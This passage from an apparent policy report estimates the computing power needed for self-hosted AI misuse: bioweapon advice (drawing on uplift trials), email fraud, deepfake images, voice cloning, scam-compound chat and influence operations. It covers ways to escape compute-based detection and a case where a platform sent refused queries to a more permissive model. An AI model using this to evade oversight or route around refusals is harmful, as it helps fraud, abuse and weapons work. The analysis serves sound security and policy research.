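People who say that something takes "a lot of compute" may mean any of four quantities. The first is the total work, which is 100 million tokens in every row of the table. The second is the work per second, which determines how many chips the library needs and is 43,200 times greater in the bottom row than in the top one. The third is the duration, which falls as the number of chips rises. The fourth is concentration, meaning how much of the hardware is in one place. The table does not show concentration, because the library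 could put its 834 accelerators in one building or rent about a hundred servers in different cities.

A cloud company bills for total computing, in chip-hours, while satellite analysts and utilities are more likely to notice how concentrated the computing is. A utility is also more likely to overlook an unusual load that lasts an hour than one that lasts all year. Someone who wants to avoid attention can make the same total less concentrated by extending the deadline or spreading the work over many sites. Spreading it is fairly easy when the job consists of separate requests, because the machines do not need to exchange data as they do in training.

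Some work has a deadline that the user cannot extend. For example, a person in a live conversation expects an answer within seconds. Other work cannot go much faster, because the model has to finish each step before starting the next. An agent that has to write a million tokens in sequence needs about seven hours at 40 tokens per second, and a second gaming card running its own copy of the model will not help. Extra chips can speed up a single request to some extent, but this is expensive. SemiAnalysis reports that specialised software reached 340 tokens per second by using a server of eight B200s for one request at a time.

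### The hardware floor

The throughput formula sometimes gives an answer of less than one chip. The model still has to fit in memory, however, so the user cannot go below the hardware floor:

hardware floor = memory the model needs ÷ memory per accelerator, rounded up

Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 500 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for an H100 and 180 for a B200, so the weights need at least seven H100s or three B200s. In practice operators often use four or eight chips, which also leaves memory for the conversations. In their tests for *AMD Instinct MI355X GPU platform vs NVIDIA HGX B200 GPU platform*, Lewis, Fellows and Moccari (2026) ran each copy of Kimi K2.6 on four server chips and each copy of gpt-oss-120b on one.

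A 1,000-token answer from Kimi K2.6 takes 6.4 × 10^13 operations, which an H100 at full speed could perform in less than a tenth of a second. Asking that one question still requires seven H100s, worth about $210,000 at 2025 prices. Renting a server with eight H100s for an hour would instead cost $16, at Hyperstack's quoted rate of $2 an hour for each. This hardware minimum makes a single question more visible than you would expect from the operation count alone, though the rental would be short and cheap.

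The number of accelerators needed is the larger of the floor and the result of the throughput formula. A user who rents enough hardware to ask a large model one question can run dozens of conversations on it at once, so the number of accelerators hardly grows until they are near capacity. The floor depends on which model the user chooses and how far they compress it, so it offers little protection against harms for which a smaller model is good enough.

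### Where the token counts come from

The number of tokens is usually the weakest part of an estimate. No outsider counts the tokens a private computer processes, so the evidence comes mostly from hosted services, which count tokens to bill their customers, and from trials in which researchers keep records. Epoch AI cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models, showing that the average request had about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. Epoch AI also estimates that Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens a day, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. A gaming card at home would need about seven hours to generate that much output and another three or four to process the input.

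Self-hosted use may take more or fewer tokens. Knoop and Holtmann put the cost of electricity at between 0.1 and 4 cents per million tokens, so someone who already owns a graphics card has little reason to limit token use. A weaker model may also need more attempts at a hard task. But a model with its safeguards removed uses no tokens on refusals.

Much of what is publicly known about how people misuse AI also comes from hosted services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). All the cases involve Anthropic's Claude models, mostly the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. Its Fable and Mythos-class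 models appear only in one distillation case.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical, so they cannot show how common each kind of misuse is. They also leave out anyone the company failed to catch and anyone who used an open-weight model at home. They are better evidence of what criminals and governments want from a model and how those groups divide work between people and software. Using them to estimate the computing needed for self-hosting requires assuming that an open-weight model could do the same work with a similar number of tokens. That is more plausible for writing scam messages than for breaking into a well-defended network, where a weaker model might fail however many tokens it used.

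## Weapons advice: harm from a few questions

Advising one person on how to make a biological or chemical weapon takes very little computing power, because the model only has to generate text as fast as the person reads. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 6 tokens per second, while a gaming card can generate 40. The margin is smaller if the model reasons at length before answering, since it then generates many tokens that nobody reads, but one card can still keep up with one reader.

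It is harder to tell whether the advice would help. Researchers measure this as uplift, or how much better people do a task with a model than with the internet alone. The published trials are mostly about biology, and the largest also recorded how much text participants got from the models.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is an AI model that reads and writes text.) The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus, using harmless materials. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet.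 The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions. In that respect they were much like someone running a model at home.

The models made no measurable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

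With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. They calculate that a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* cites the result as grounds for "some confidence" that there was no large effect. That seems fair for a very large effect, but a doubling would also matter.

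There were signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

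### What the advice would have cost to run at home

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Their totals for the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. At 40 tokens per second, one gaming graphics card would generate 1.4 million tokens in just under 10 hours, using about 5.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Spread over 39 sessions, that is about 15 minutes per session.

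The published count appears to cover only the text the models generated, so the card would also need time to process the prompts. Even at 25 prompt tokens per generated token, the ratio Epoch AI assumed for Meta's employees, this would add only about five hours.

Heavier use did not predict success either, at least in cell culture, the only task where enough people succeeded for Hong and colleagues to check. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no benefit from heavier use or a fairly large one. But if the pattern is real, counting tokens would be a poor way to find dangerous users, even for someone able to count them, because a person who asks a few good questions might learn more than one who asks all day.

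The participants used the best models of mid-2025. If small open-weight models still trail the best models by about a year, as Epoch AI's figures suggested, a gaming graphics card can now run a model of roughly that quality. Most participants in the model group sent photographs of their work, so a home user wanting the same help would need a model that accepts images.

### Why the models helped so little

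One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and the participants who had models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping.

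Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a different explanation, based on the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and did the analysis with the think tank RAND. They re-examined a planning step in one of the core tasks that participants could do entirely on a computer. Many of the 56 people in the model group who were originally scored as passing this step had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded. Only 12 finished the task, so the original scoring had made it look as though most of the 56 failed during the practical work.

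| How the step is scored | People with a workable plan | Finished the task | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scoring | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| Rescored from the notebooks | 29 | 12 | 41% |

The 29 may also have been more careful workers, so 41 per cent probably overestimates how well the others would have done with a good plan. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. They also found that the models often gave wrong advice, especially when prompts were vague, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, repeating the trial with current models could show more uplift, and the 2025 result will become less reassuring with each new generation of models.

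SecureBio's scientists also doubt that lack of practical skill is much of a barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) separates basic techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from the ability to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. The trial partly supports their view, since far more novices managed cell culture than the organisers had expected. But almost nobody completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, with or without a model, which lends some support to their critics.

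### Novices at a computer

Models help novices much more when the work is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology experience eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants with no science background answered the written questions, and 47 with programming experience did the longer computer-based tasks. Participants who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87).

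Experts had taken four of the eight tests using the internet alone, and the novices with models beat them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time, so the comparison probably favors the novices. The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not using the models as well as they could, which agrees with what Rodriguez and colleagues saw in the laboratory transcripts.

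Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. A gaming card generating text nonstop for 13 hours would produce 1.9 million tokens and use 7.5 kilowatt-hours, so a home computer could easily handle these tasks too. The participants had stronger models than a gaming card could run at the time. They could also compare answers from several models, but that takes only a few more hours.

The two trials are compatible, because a novice with a model can answer questions that used to require an expert but may still be unable to do the work the answers describe. This makes the effect on risk hard to judge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They presumably expected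 other obstacles to remain. Their record on this subject is modest, since forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks, and both figures were far too high.

### Experts may gain more

Experts can use a model's help in ways that novices cannot, because they recognise wrong answers, know which follow-up questions to ask, and often have a laboratory. They are also much more likely to succeed to begin with. Suppose a novice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out some dangerous project and an expert has a 1 in 5 chance (both numbers are made up). A model that doubled both chances would add 0.1 percentage points for the novice and 20 for the expert, so it would take 200 such novices to add as much risk as one expert. This doesn't settle which group matters more, because there are far more novices than experts and hardly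 anyone in either group wants to do harm. But it does mean that we can't infer much about the total risk from a trial that shows little uplift for novices.

The evidence on experts comes from written exercises. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an early OpenAI trial with 100 participants, half of them experts and half students. In that trial, GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, which is at least in the expected direction.

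Later results are stronger. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety document published with the model) reports a trial with biologists who had doctorates. The biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans had flaws that would have made them fail.

By September, Anthropic had a newer model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot yet replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months in biology, as they do in general, one could have comparable abilities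 by early 2027. Anthropic can restrict its own model, which is not possible with a downloaded one. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general release of the latest version has strong biology safeguards, and biomedical research organisations have to apply for the less restricted version.

As of mid-2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of experts. Cost is part of the reason, though perhaps not the main one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the price of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, comparable to some of the leading written biology tests. But it adds that the trial took four people over a year of dedicated work. Several generations of models can come out in that time. Experts are also harder to recruit than students.

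The newest trial of open-weight models had only 20 participants. Reflection AI compared results from people using its own Beam model with results from people using Moonshot's Kimi K3, and found that Beam gave no material uplift over K3. The result helps in deciding whether releasing Beam adds to the danger, but it cannot show how much either model helps compared with the internet.

### Five cases from a hosted service

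Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five biological cases that are the best evidence of how experts use models for worrying research. All five involved working scientists in places where the company doesn't offer its service. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and the same research could have led to medicines or vaccines.

In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous virus. Anthropic's filters kept this work on its weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In another, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and the design of the experiments. Two researchers worked on toxins, and one told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

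In the remaining case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. When Claude refused a question, the platform sent it to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

None of this would take much computing at home. Suppose the first researcher received 5,000 replies, and both prompts and replies were of average length for OpenRouter. A gaming card would need about 28 hours to write the replies and four to read the prompts, and would use 18 kilowatt-hours over those weeks. The grant application needed a stronger model, but renting the 32 H100s that can run Kimi K3 costs $64 an hour.

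Anthropic found these cases because it could read the conversations. It points out that AI companies now see things about such research that governments don't. There are early signs of a move to self-hosted models, which would remove that source of information. The platform's customers were already using whichever model would answer. In a separate case about conventional weapons, a researcher with links to Chinese military institutions ran a self-hosted model on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic knew about the self-hosted model only because the researcher was still using Claude.

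### Would a server or a team of agents stand out?

Seeking weapons advice from a model can use enough computing power to be noticed. Someone might want the best open-weight model, which needs a server, or might set many agents to work on a design problem. Both would use far more computing power than a conversation with a model at home.

Someone seeking weapons advice may gain little from running a model that needs a large server. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports how 13 open-weight models scored on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens. All of them, including gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single data-centre accelerator, scored between 48 and 61 per cent. The median expert scored below 31 per cent on questions from their own field. Size made little difference near the top. Beam, with 501 billion parameters, scored 61 per cent, and Kimi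 K3, with 2.8 trillion, scored 60. On a separate virology test, Kimi K3 did no better than Kimi K2.6, which is about a third of its size. Kimi K3 did lead by several points on advanced research problems, so an expert working on something new might prefer it.

For people who do use more hardware, the amounts are still modest:

| Use | Hardware | Electricity | Rent at $2 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
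| 1.4 million tokens of advice at home | 1 gaming card for 10 hours | 6 kilowatt-hours | None |
| Kimi K3 on call for all 39 laboratory sessions | 32 H100s for 156 hours | About 5,000 kilowatt-hours | About $10,000 |
| 1,000 agents writing for a week | 40 H100s for 168 hours | About 6,700 kilowatt-hours | About $13,400 |

The second row is expensive because the renter pays for 32 accelerators that sit idle while one person reads and works. A renter who saved up questions and rented the servers for an hour at a time would pay a fraction as much. The cloud company would then see only a small customer who sometimes rents four servers.

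The third row assumes that each agent generates 40 tokens per second with gpt-oss-120b, and that H100s run the model at the speed SemiAnalysis measured. Kimi K2.6 would need about 105 B200s for the same output. Agents also read a lot, which could make either figure several times larger. Many cloud companies would notice an order for a few hundred accelerators, and on the user's own premises they would draw as much power as a fairly large commercial building.

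One reason to doubt that a weapons project would need hundreds of servers is that current design tests are short. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models already match or exceed experts on a set of multi-step tasks that combine biology and programming. Reflection AI gave each model at most two and a half hours per attempt at two of these tasks. On one of them, Beam succeeded in 82 per cent of its completed attempts and solved every problem at least once in three tries. Three tries at the full time limit would take seven and a half hours and cost $120 on a rented server with eight H100s. Real projects would be harder and longer, but they would have to be much more so to need hundreds of servers instead of one.

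The other reason is that somebody has to test the designs. A small group with one laboratory could test only a few, so the thousandth AI agent would probably add much less than the tenth. A state programme with many laboratories could use more agents, but a state can also run them in its own data centre, leaving no records with a cloud company.

If someone did rent hundreds of accelerators for this, the cloud company would notice the order. But it could hardly tell the order from one placed by a drug company, because designing medicines takes similar software and machines.

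### Where the harm could show instead

A weapon has to be made outside the computer, which leaves records unrelated to accelerators. The most useful are probably orders to companies that make DNA for researchers. Each order includes the sequence the customer wants, so it can reveal something about the purpose, unlike a bill for chip-hours. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) supports requiring these companies to screen orders and keep full records of them. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also endorsed this requirement.

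Buying laboratory equipment and supplies is a weaker signal, because so many people do it for innocent reasons. Jia and colleagues note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that about 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering living things each year. Amateurs also work in community laboratories, and a few have built their own at home. Records of these purchases, like computing records, would therefore be more useful to investigators who already had a suspect.

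The Active Site trial cannot show how often would-be attackers would give themselves away at this stage, because Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A novice acting alone would have to acquire both, possibly setting up in a rented room and ordering under a name that no supplier had seen before.

An order from an expert at an established institution looks routine, because it usually is. The scientists in Anthropic's cases worked in or with such institutions, some of which had high-security laboratories. Colleagues, safety committees and funders would be better placed to notice something wrong. At least two of the five cases involved grant applications, which a funding body was meant to read. In several cases, though, the funder was a state, which may have wanted the research that the application described.

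## Fraud, fake images and bot posts: a simulation of past campaigns

Weapons advice takes little computing because only one person has to read it. Fraud and fake posts are aimed at thousands of people, but Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, estimates in *Small models, big threats* that ten old data-centre chips would be enough to repeat any of four kinds of past campaign with AI.

### Four campaigns on an old chip

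Puri used historical cases to set the size of each campaign. A thousand posts and a million posts need very different amounts of computing, and the harm either would do is hard to predict.

| Campaign | What the models produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Company email fraud | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens | 15–30 days |
| Fake nude images | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Live voice cloning | One spoken reply, from 10–30 tokens of text | 1–2 seconds |
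| Political bot posts | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days |

The email case comes from Ubiquiti, a networking company that lost more than $46 million in 2015 to criminals who posed as employees and asked colleagues to wire money. Puri assumes that the criminals already have access to the company's email accounts. The posts come from a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that tweeted about 65,000 divisive messages around the Brexit referendum.

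The other two cases are less closely based on past events. DeepNude was a 2019 program that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Puri's figure of 100,000 images seems to come from the program's download count, not a count of images. For voice cloning, Puri cites a survey in which a quarter of American adults had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. The simulation covers one automated conversation, so it gives the computing power needed for one call rather than a campaign.

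Puri ran small open models on an Nvidia V100, an accelerator from 2017, and used profiling software to count the operations behind each text, image or piece of audio. The text models were Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, and the image model was Stable Diffusion XL. The speed an attacker needs is then:

speed needed = operations for all texts, images and audio ÷ time available

A similar calculation gives the memory speed. Puri ran both calculations many times, drawing the number of items, their length, the deadline and the size of the text model (2 to 30 billion parameters) at random from set ranges, and kept the middle 95 per cent of the results. Puri then multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for extra work, such as researching victims online, and divided the lower ones by ten to allow for more efficient software.

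Ten V100s were fast enough even for the raised upper estimates, and Puri notes that they would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay. Without the tenfold margin, one V100 would be fast enough. But it might not have enough memory, since the simulation doesn't check memory capacity, only memory speed. A 30-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter needs 60 gigabytes, more than a V100 holds. At 4 bits, it fits on a 32-gigabyte gaming card.

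### Checking the botnet by hand

The smallest version of the botnet is 50,000 posts of 50 tokens, or 2.5 million tokens, and the largest is 100,000 posts of 100 tokens, or 10 million. At 40 tokens per second, the throughput formula shows that one gaming card would take 17 to 69 hours and use 10 to 40 kilowatt-hours. Processing the 150-token prompts that Puri assumes would add about two hours at most.

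The attacker has at least 15 days, so the graphics card could be idle most of the time. Over 15 days, the largest version needs an average of fewer than 8 tokens per second, a little faster than a person reads. An attacker in a hurry could generate the posts in batches. At the speed Knoop and Holtmann measured with a small model on an RTX 5090, 10 million tokens would take 36 minutes.

The number of people who see the posts doesn't affect the result, because the model writes each post once and the social network delivers it to ten readers or ten million. Email fraud needs separate text for each target, but emails are short. At 500 tokens each, 25,000 emails come to 12.5 million tokens, or 87 hours on one card. The losses don't depend much on the number of tokens, since one believable email to the right employee can cost a company more than thousands that nobody answers.

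### Ordinary work of the same size

A government might respond by lowering its computing thresholds to cover campaigns like these. To see what else lower thresholds would cover, Puri estimated the total operations for five ordinary uses of AI. The table adds the email and botnet campaigns, with their operations calculated as 2 × parameters × tokens.

| Work | Amount | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
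| Transcribing phone calls | 20 call-centre workers, 8 hours | 10–100 |
| Screening email for phishing | 1,000 employees, 8 hours | 100–1,000 |
| **Fraudulent emails** | 2,500–25,000 emails | 1,000–750,000 |
| **Bot posts** | 50,000–100,000 posts | 10,000–600,000 |
| Recognising objects from a self-driving car | 4 hours | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting protein structures with AlphaFold | 559 proteins | 100,000–1,000,000 |
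| Training a recommendation system | One training run | 1,000,000–10,000,000 |

The table doesn't support Puri's claim that each ordinary workload needs more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. Only the recommendation system clearly needs more than both campaigns, while call transcription and email screening need less than the botnet. Even after Puri cuts the botnet's lower estimate tenfold, it is still well above call transcription.

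The email-screening figure also contains an arithmetic mistake. Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails by 100 tokens and gets 800,000 tokens, but the answer is 10 million. With the 500-million-parameter model Puri assumes, the corrected figure is about 10,000 trillion operations. This raises email screening to the bottom of the botnet's range, which helps Puri's case but isn't enough to support the claim.

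Elsewhere Puri says only that harmful and ordinary workloads overlap a great deal, which is correct and enough for the policy argument. A threshold low enough to catch the botnet would also catch biologists, online shops and self-driving cars. On Puri's figures, the object-recognition software in one self-driving car performs about 0.64 trillion operations per second, while the largest version of the botnet averages 0.46 trillion per second over 15 days.

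### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation assumes that the campaigns work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can carry them out, but cites experiments that test parts of a campaign. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people recognised fake faces and voices only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These results make it plausible that a single message or picture would succeed, but a fraud also needs a believable story and somewhere for the victim to send the money.

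Puri measured text models from 2023, and models of the same size have improved a great deal since. That makes it safer to assume success, but the computing estimate could be too low, because newer models often reason at length before they answer. Puri's tenfold margin may not cover this. If a model used 20,000 tokens of reasoning for each of 25,000 emails, it would generate 500 million tokens, 40 times as many as in the largest version Puri simulated. One gaming card handling one email at a time would take 145 days, so the attacker would need ten cards to finish in 15 days. A server accelerator generating 2,000 tokens per second would finish in less than three days.

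Puri also doesn't simulate agents that look up each victim, choose an approach and follow up on replies. Such agents would read web pages and old messages as well as write, and the amount of text would vary so much between victims that a fixed multiplier is little more than a guess.

Another limitation is that past campaigns were only as large as people could manage with the tools of the time, and someone with a language model might write more than 100,000 posts. But even a botnet a hundred times as large would need only a billion tokens, which one server accelerator could generate in about six days. For posts that nobody has to answer, the attacker would probably run out of convincing accounts long before computing power.

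### Fake sexual images from home computers

Recent criminal cases show people do make images on this scale at home. In January 2026, police in Japan arrested a 31-year-old man from Sapporo on suspicion of selling fake sexual images of actresses and pop singers. According to The Star's *Man in Sapporo held on suspicion of creating sexual deepfakes* (2026), police suspect he used free software on his home computer, trained it on pictures of the women, and made at least 500,000 images of about 300 people. They believe he earned about $70,000.

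This is more than three times the top of Puri's range. Suppose that each image took ten seconds, which is probably slow for a recent gaming card:

| Case | Images | Time on one card at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, sentenced in 2026 | About 3,100, some of them real | At most 9 hours |
| Wisconsin, arrested in 2024 | More than 13,000 | 36 hours |
| Akita, Japan, arrested in 2025 | About 20,000 | 56 hours |
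| Puri's simulation | 75,000–150,000 | 9–17 days |
| Sapporo, arrested in 2026 | About 520,000 | 60 days |

Generating the Sapporo images would have taken about 830 kilowatt-hours with an RTX 5090 at full power. Spread over two years, that is about two hours of use a day, which a utility would have no reason to notice. The suspect was much easier to notice online, because he advertised on X and Instagram and sold access through two membership sites.

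He may have published only a small share of the images he made. Adnkronos' *Tokyo Police Arrest Man over Sexual Deepfakes of Celebrities* (2026) reports that police found 520,000 images on his computer but believe he uploaded at least 2,200, for about 80 subscribers. A gaming graphics card could make 2,200 images in about six hours.

The Ohio case involved far fewer images but very serious harm. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a man received 15 years in prison for crimes that included stalking and threatening women and making sexual images of children. Cole doesn't report where he ran the software, but any gaming graphics card could have produced that many images. The police learned of him from the women he threatened.

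In the Akita case, the suspect allegedly sold images of 262 women for about $8,000, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan arrests man in first AI porn case involving deepfakes*. The Wisconsin defendant allegedly used a modified version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make sexual images of children. The Independent reports that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in his case that the US Constitution protects the possession of AI-generated sexual images of children at home if they don't depict a particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*. He still faces charges of producing and distributing such images.

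Someone who wants fake images of a particular person usually has to fine-tune the model first, which takes little computing too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that this could be done with as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. If the Sapporo suspect did this for each of his 300 victims, it would have added about 75 hours.

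Many users can skip even that step. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Of the roughly 2,000 variants they analysed more closely, 96 per cent depicted women. A download doesn't prove that anyone made a sexual image, but many of the variants had labels such as "sexy" or "porn". The operators of sites like Civitai can see which variants people upload and download, which is far better evidence of the variants' purpose than the electricity used to run them.

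### Voices and faces in live calls

A live call leaves the caller's software almost no time to work, but a laptop can be fast enough. In *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, Alobera, López and Lasa describe getting live voice cloning to work on a laptop whose graphics chip had only 4 gigabytes of memory. They did this at NCC Group, a security company that tests its clients' defences with their permission. Their system needs no language model, because a person does the talking and the software only changes the voice. Puri's automated caller, by contrast, has to transcribe the victim's words, write an answer and speak it within a second or two.

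Live face-swapping also works on a laptop. A reporter for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* tested Haotian AI, a program marketed to scammers, on a gaming laptop and saw another person appear on a video call with the reporter's face. The investigation, quoted in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, found that the program had earned its makers more than $4 million and linked it to businesses that serve scam compounds in Southeast Asia.

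The evidence for live voice cloning in real frauds is weaker. The security company Group-IB, quoted in *Here’s how deepfake vishing attacks work*, said in 2025 that criminals' use of the technique "remains limited", although it expected this to change.

Unlike a botnet, automated calling needs more hardware as the number of simultaneous victims grows. If 1,000 calls each needed a 30-token reply within the same second, generating the text would take 15 server accelerators running at 2,000 tokens per second each, and the speech models would need more hardware. A cloud company would see a customer renting a few servers, much as an ordinary call centre might.

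### Replacing the staff of a scam compound

Romance scams could need more computing than anything Puri simulated, because the scammer has to chat with each victim for weeks. Criminal groups now run these scams from guarded compounds with large staffs, many of whom were trafficked. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent found victims and built their trust, mostly by following scripts.

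Suppose those 260 or so people were each chatting with 30 victims and sending each victim 50 messages a day. A model that replaced them would have to write 390,000 messages a day, or about 4.5 per second. In SemiAnalysis' test with gpt-oss-120b, an H100 handled about one request per second, reading 8,000 tokens and writing 1,000 for each, which leaves plenty of room for the chat history and some reasoning. Five H100s would therefore be enough on average, though the operators might want a second server for busy hours. At $2 an hour each, the five would cost $240 a day, or less than a dollar a day for each person replaced.

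So far the compounds don't seem to self-host their text models. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. They also said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying a provider to automate the chats. But the interviews date from late 2024 and 2025, and the rental estimate suggests that cost won't deter the compounds from automating for much longer.

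Scammers also need the privacy of self-hosting less than people seeking weapons advice do, because scam messages look harmless. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them.

A model may also be good at scamming people. In a week-long experiment, 22 volunteers each chatted with a person and with an AI agent, believing that both were human. 46 per cent installed a harmless app when the agent asked them to, compared with 18 per cent when the person asked. The sample was small, the human partners were not experienced scammers, and the agent used closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But open-weight models trail closed ones by months rather than years, so someone could probably repeat this today with a self-hosted model.

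Automation would make these operations harder to find. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam compounds. Police can raid a compound, and workers sometimes escape and describe what happened there. Five accelerators draw about 5 kilowatts and could run in an office or in a rented server in another country. Victims would still have to send their money somewhere, which would leave a trail. Gressel and colleagues also expect experienced people to keep handling the final stage, persuading the victim to pay.

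## Influence operations that converse with millions

People often cite mass persuasion as the standard example of misuse that needs a lot of computing, because the audience is so large. But one gaming card could have written all the posts for the Brexit botnet in under three days, however many people saw them. The amount of computing depends on how many people share each piece of text. An operation can broadcast the same messages to everyone, tailor them to groups, or hold a continuing conversation with each person:

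| Design | Tokens the model writes | What multiplies them |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | posts × length | The number of different posts |
| Tailoring | posts × groups × length | Groups, languages and test versions |
| Conversation | people × replies × length, every day | The number of people and how long they keep talking |

### Broadcasting and tailoring

Broadcasting takes so little computing power that at least one operation seems to do it on its own machines. Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks online threats, thinks CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, is probably writing articles with two uncensored versions of Llama-3-8b, a small open-weight model from Meta. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* puts the network's earlier output at more than 19,000 articles a month. If each article were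 1,000 tokens long, an RTX 5090 gaming card could write a month's worth in about 36 hours at the 145 tokens per second that Hardware Corner measured with a model of this size.

Tailoring messages to different groups multiplies the amount of text by the number of groups, which is usually in the hundreds or thousands, not the millions. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a platform, linked to an Istanbul technology company, that targeted voters in each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies using census data and voter records. If the platform wrote ten 100-token posts a day for each of six groups in every constituency, it would need 1.3 million tokens a day, which one gaming card could generate in about nine hours at 40 tokens per second.

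*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI-run accounts may also test millions of small variations on real audiences and keep the ones that work. One server accelerator would take 14 hours to generate a million 100-token variations.

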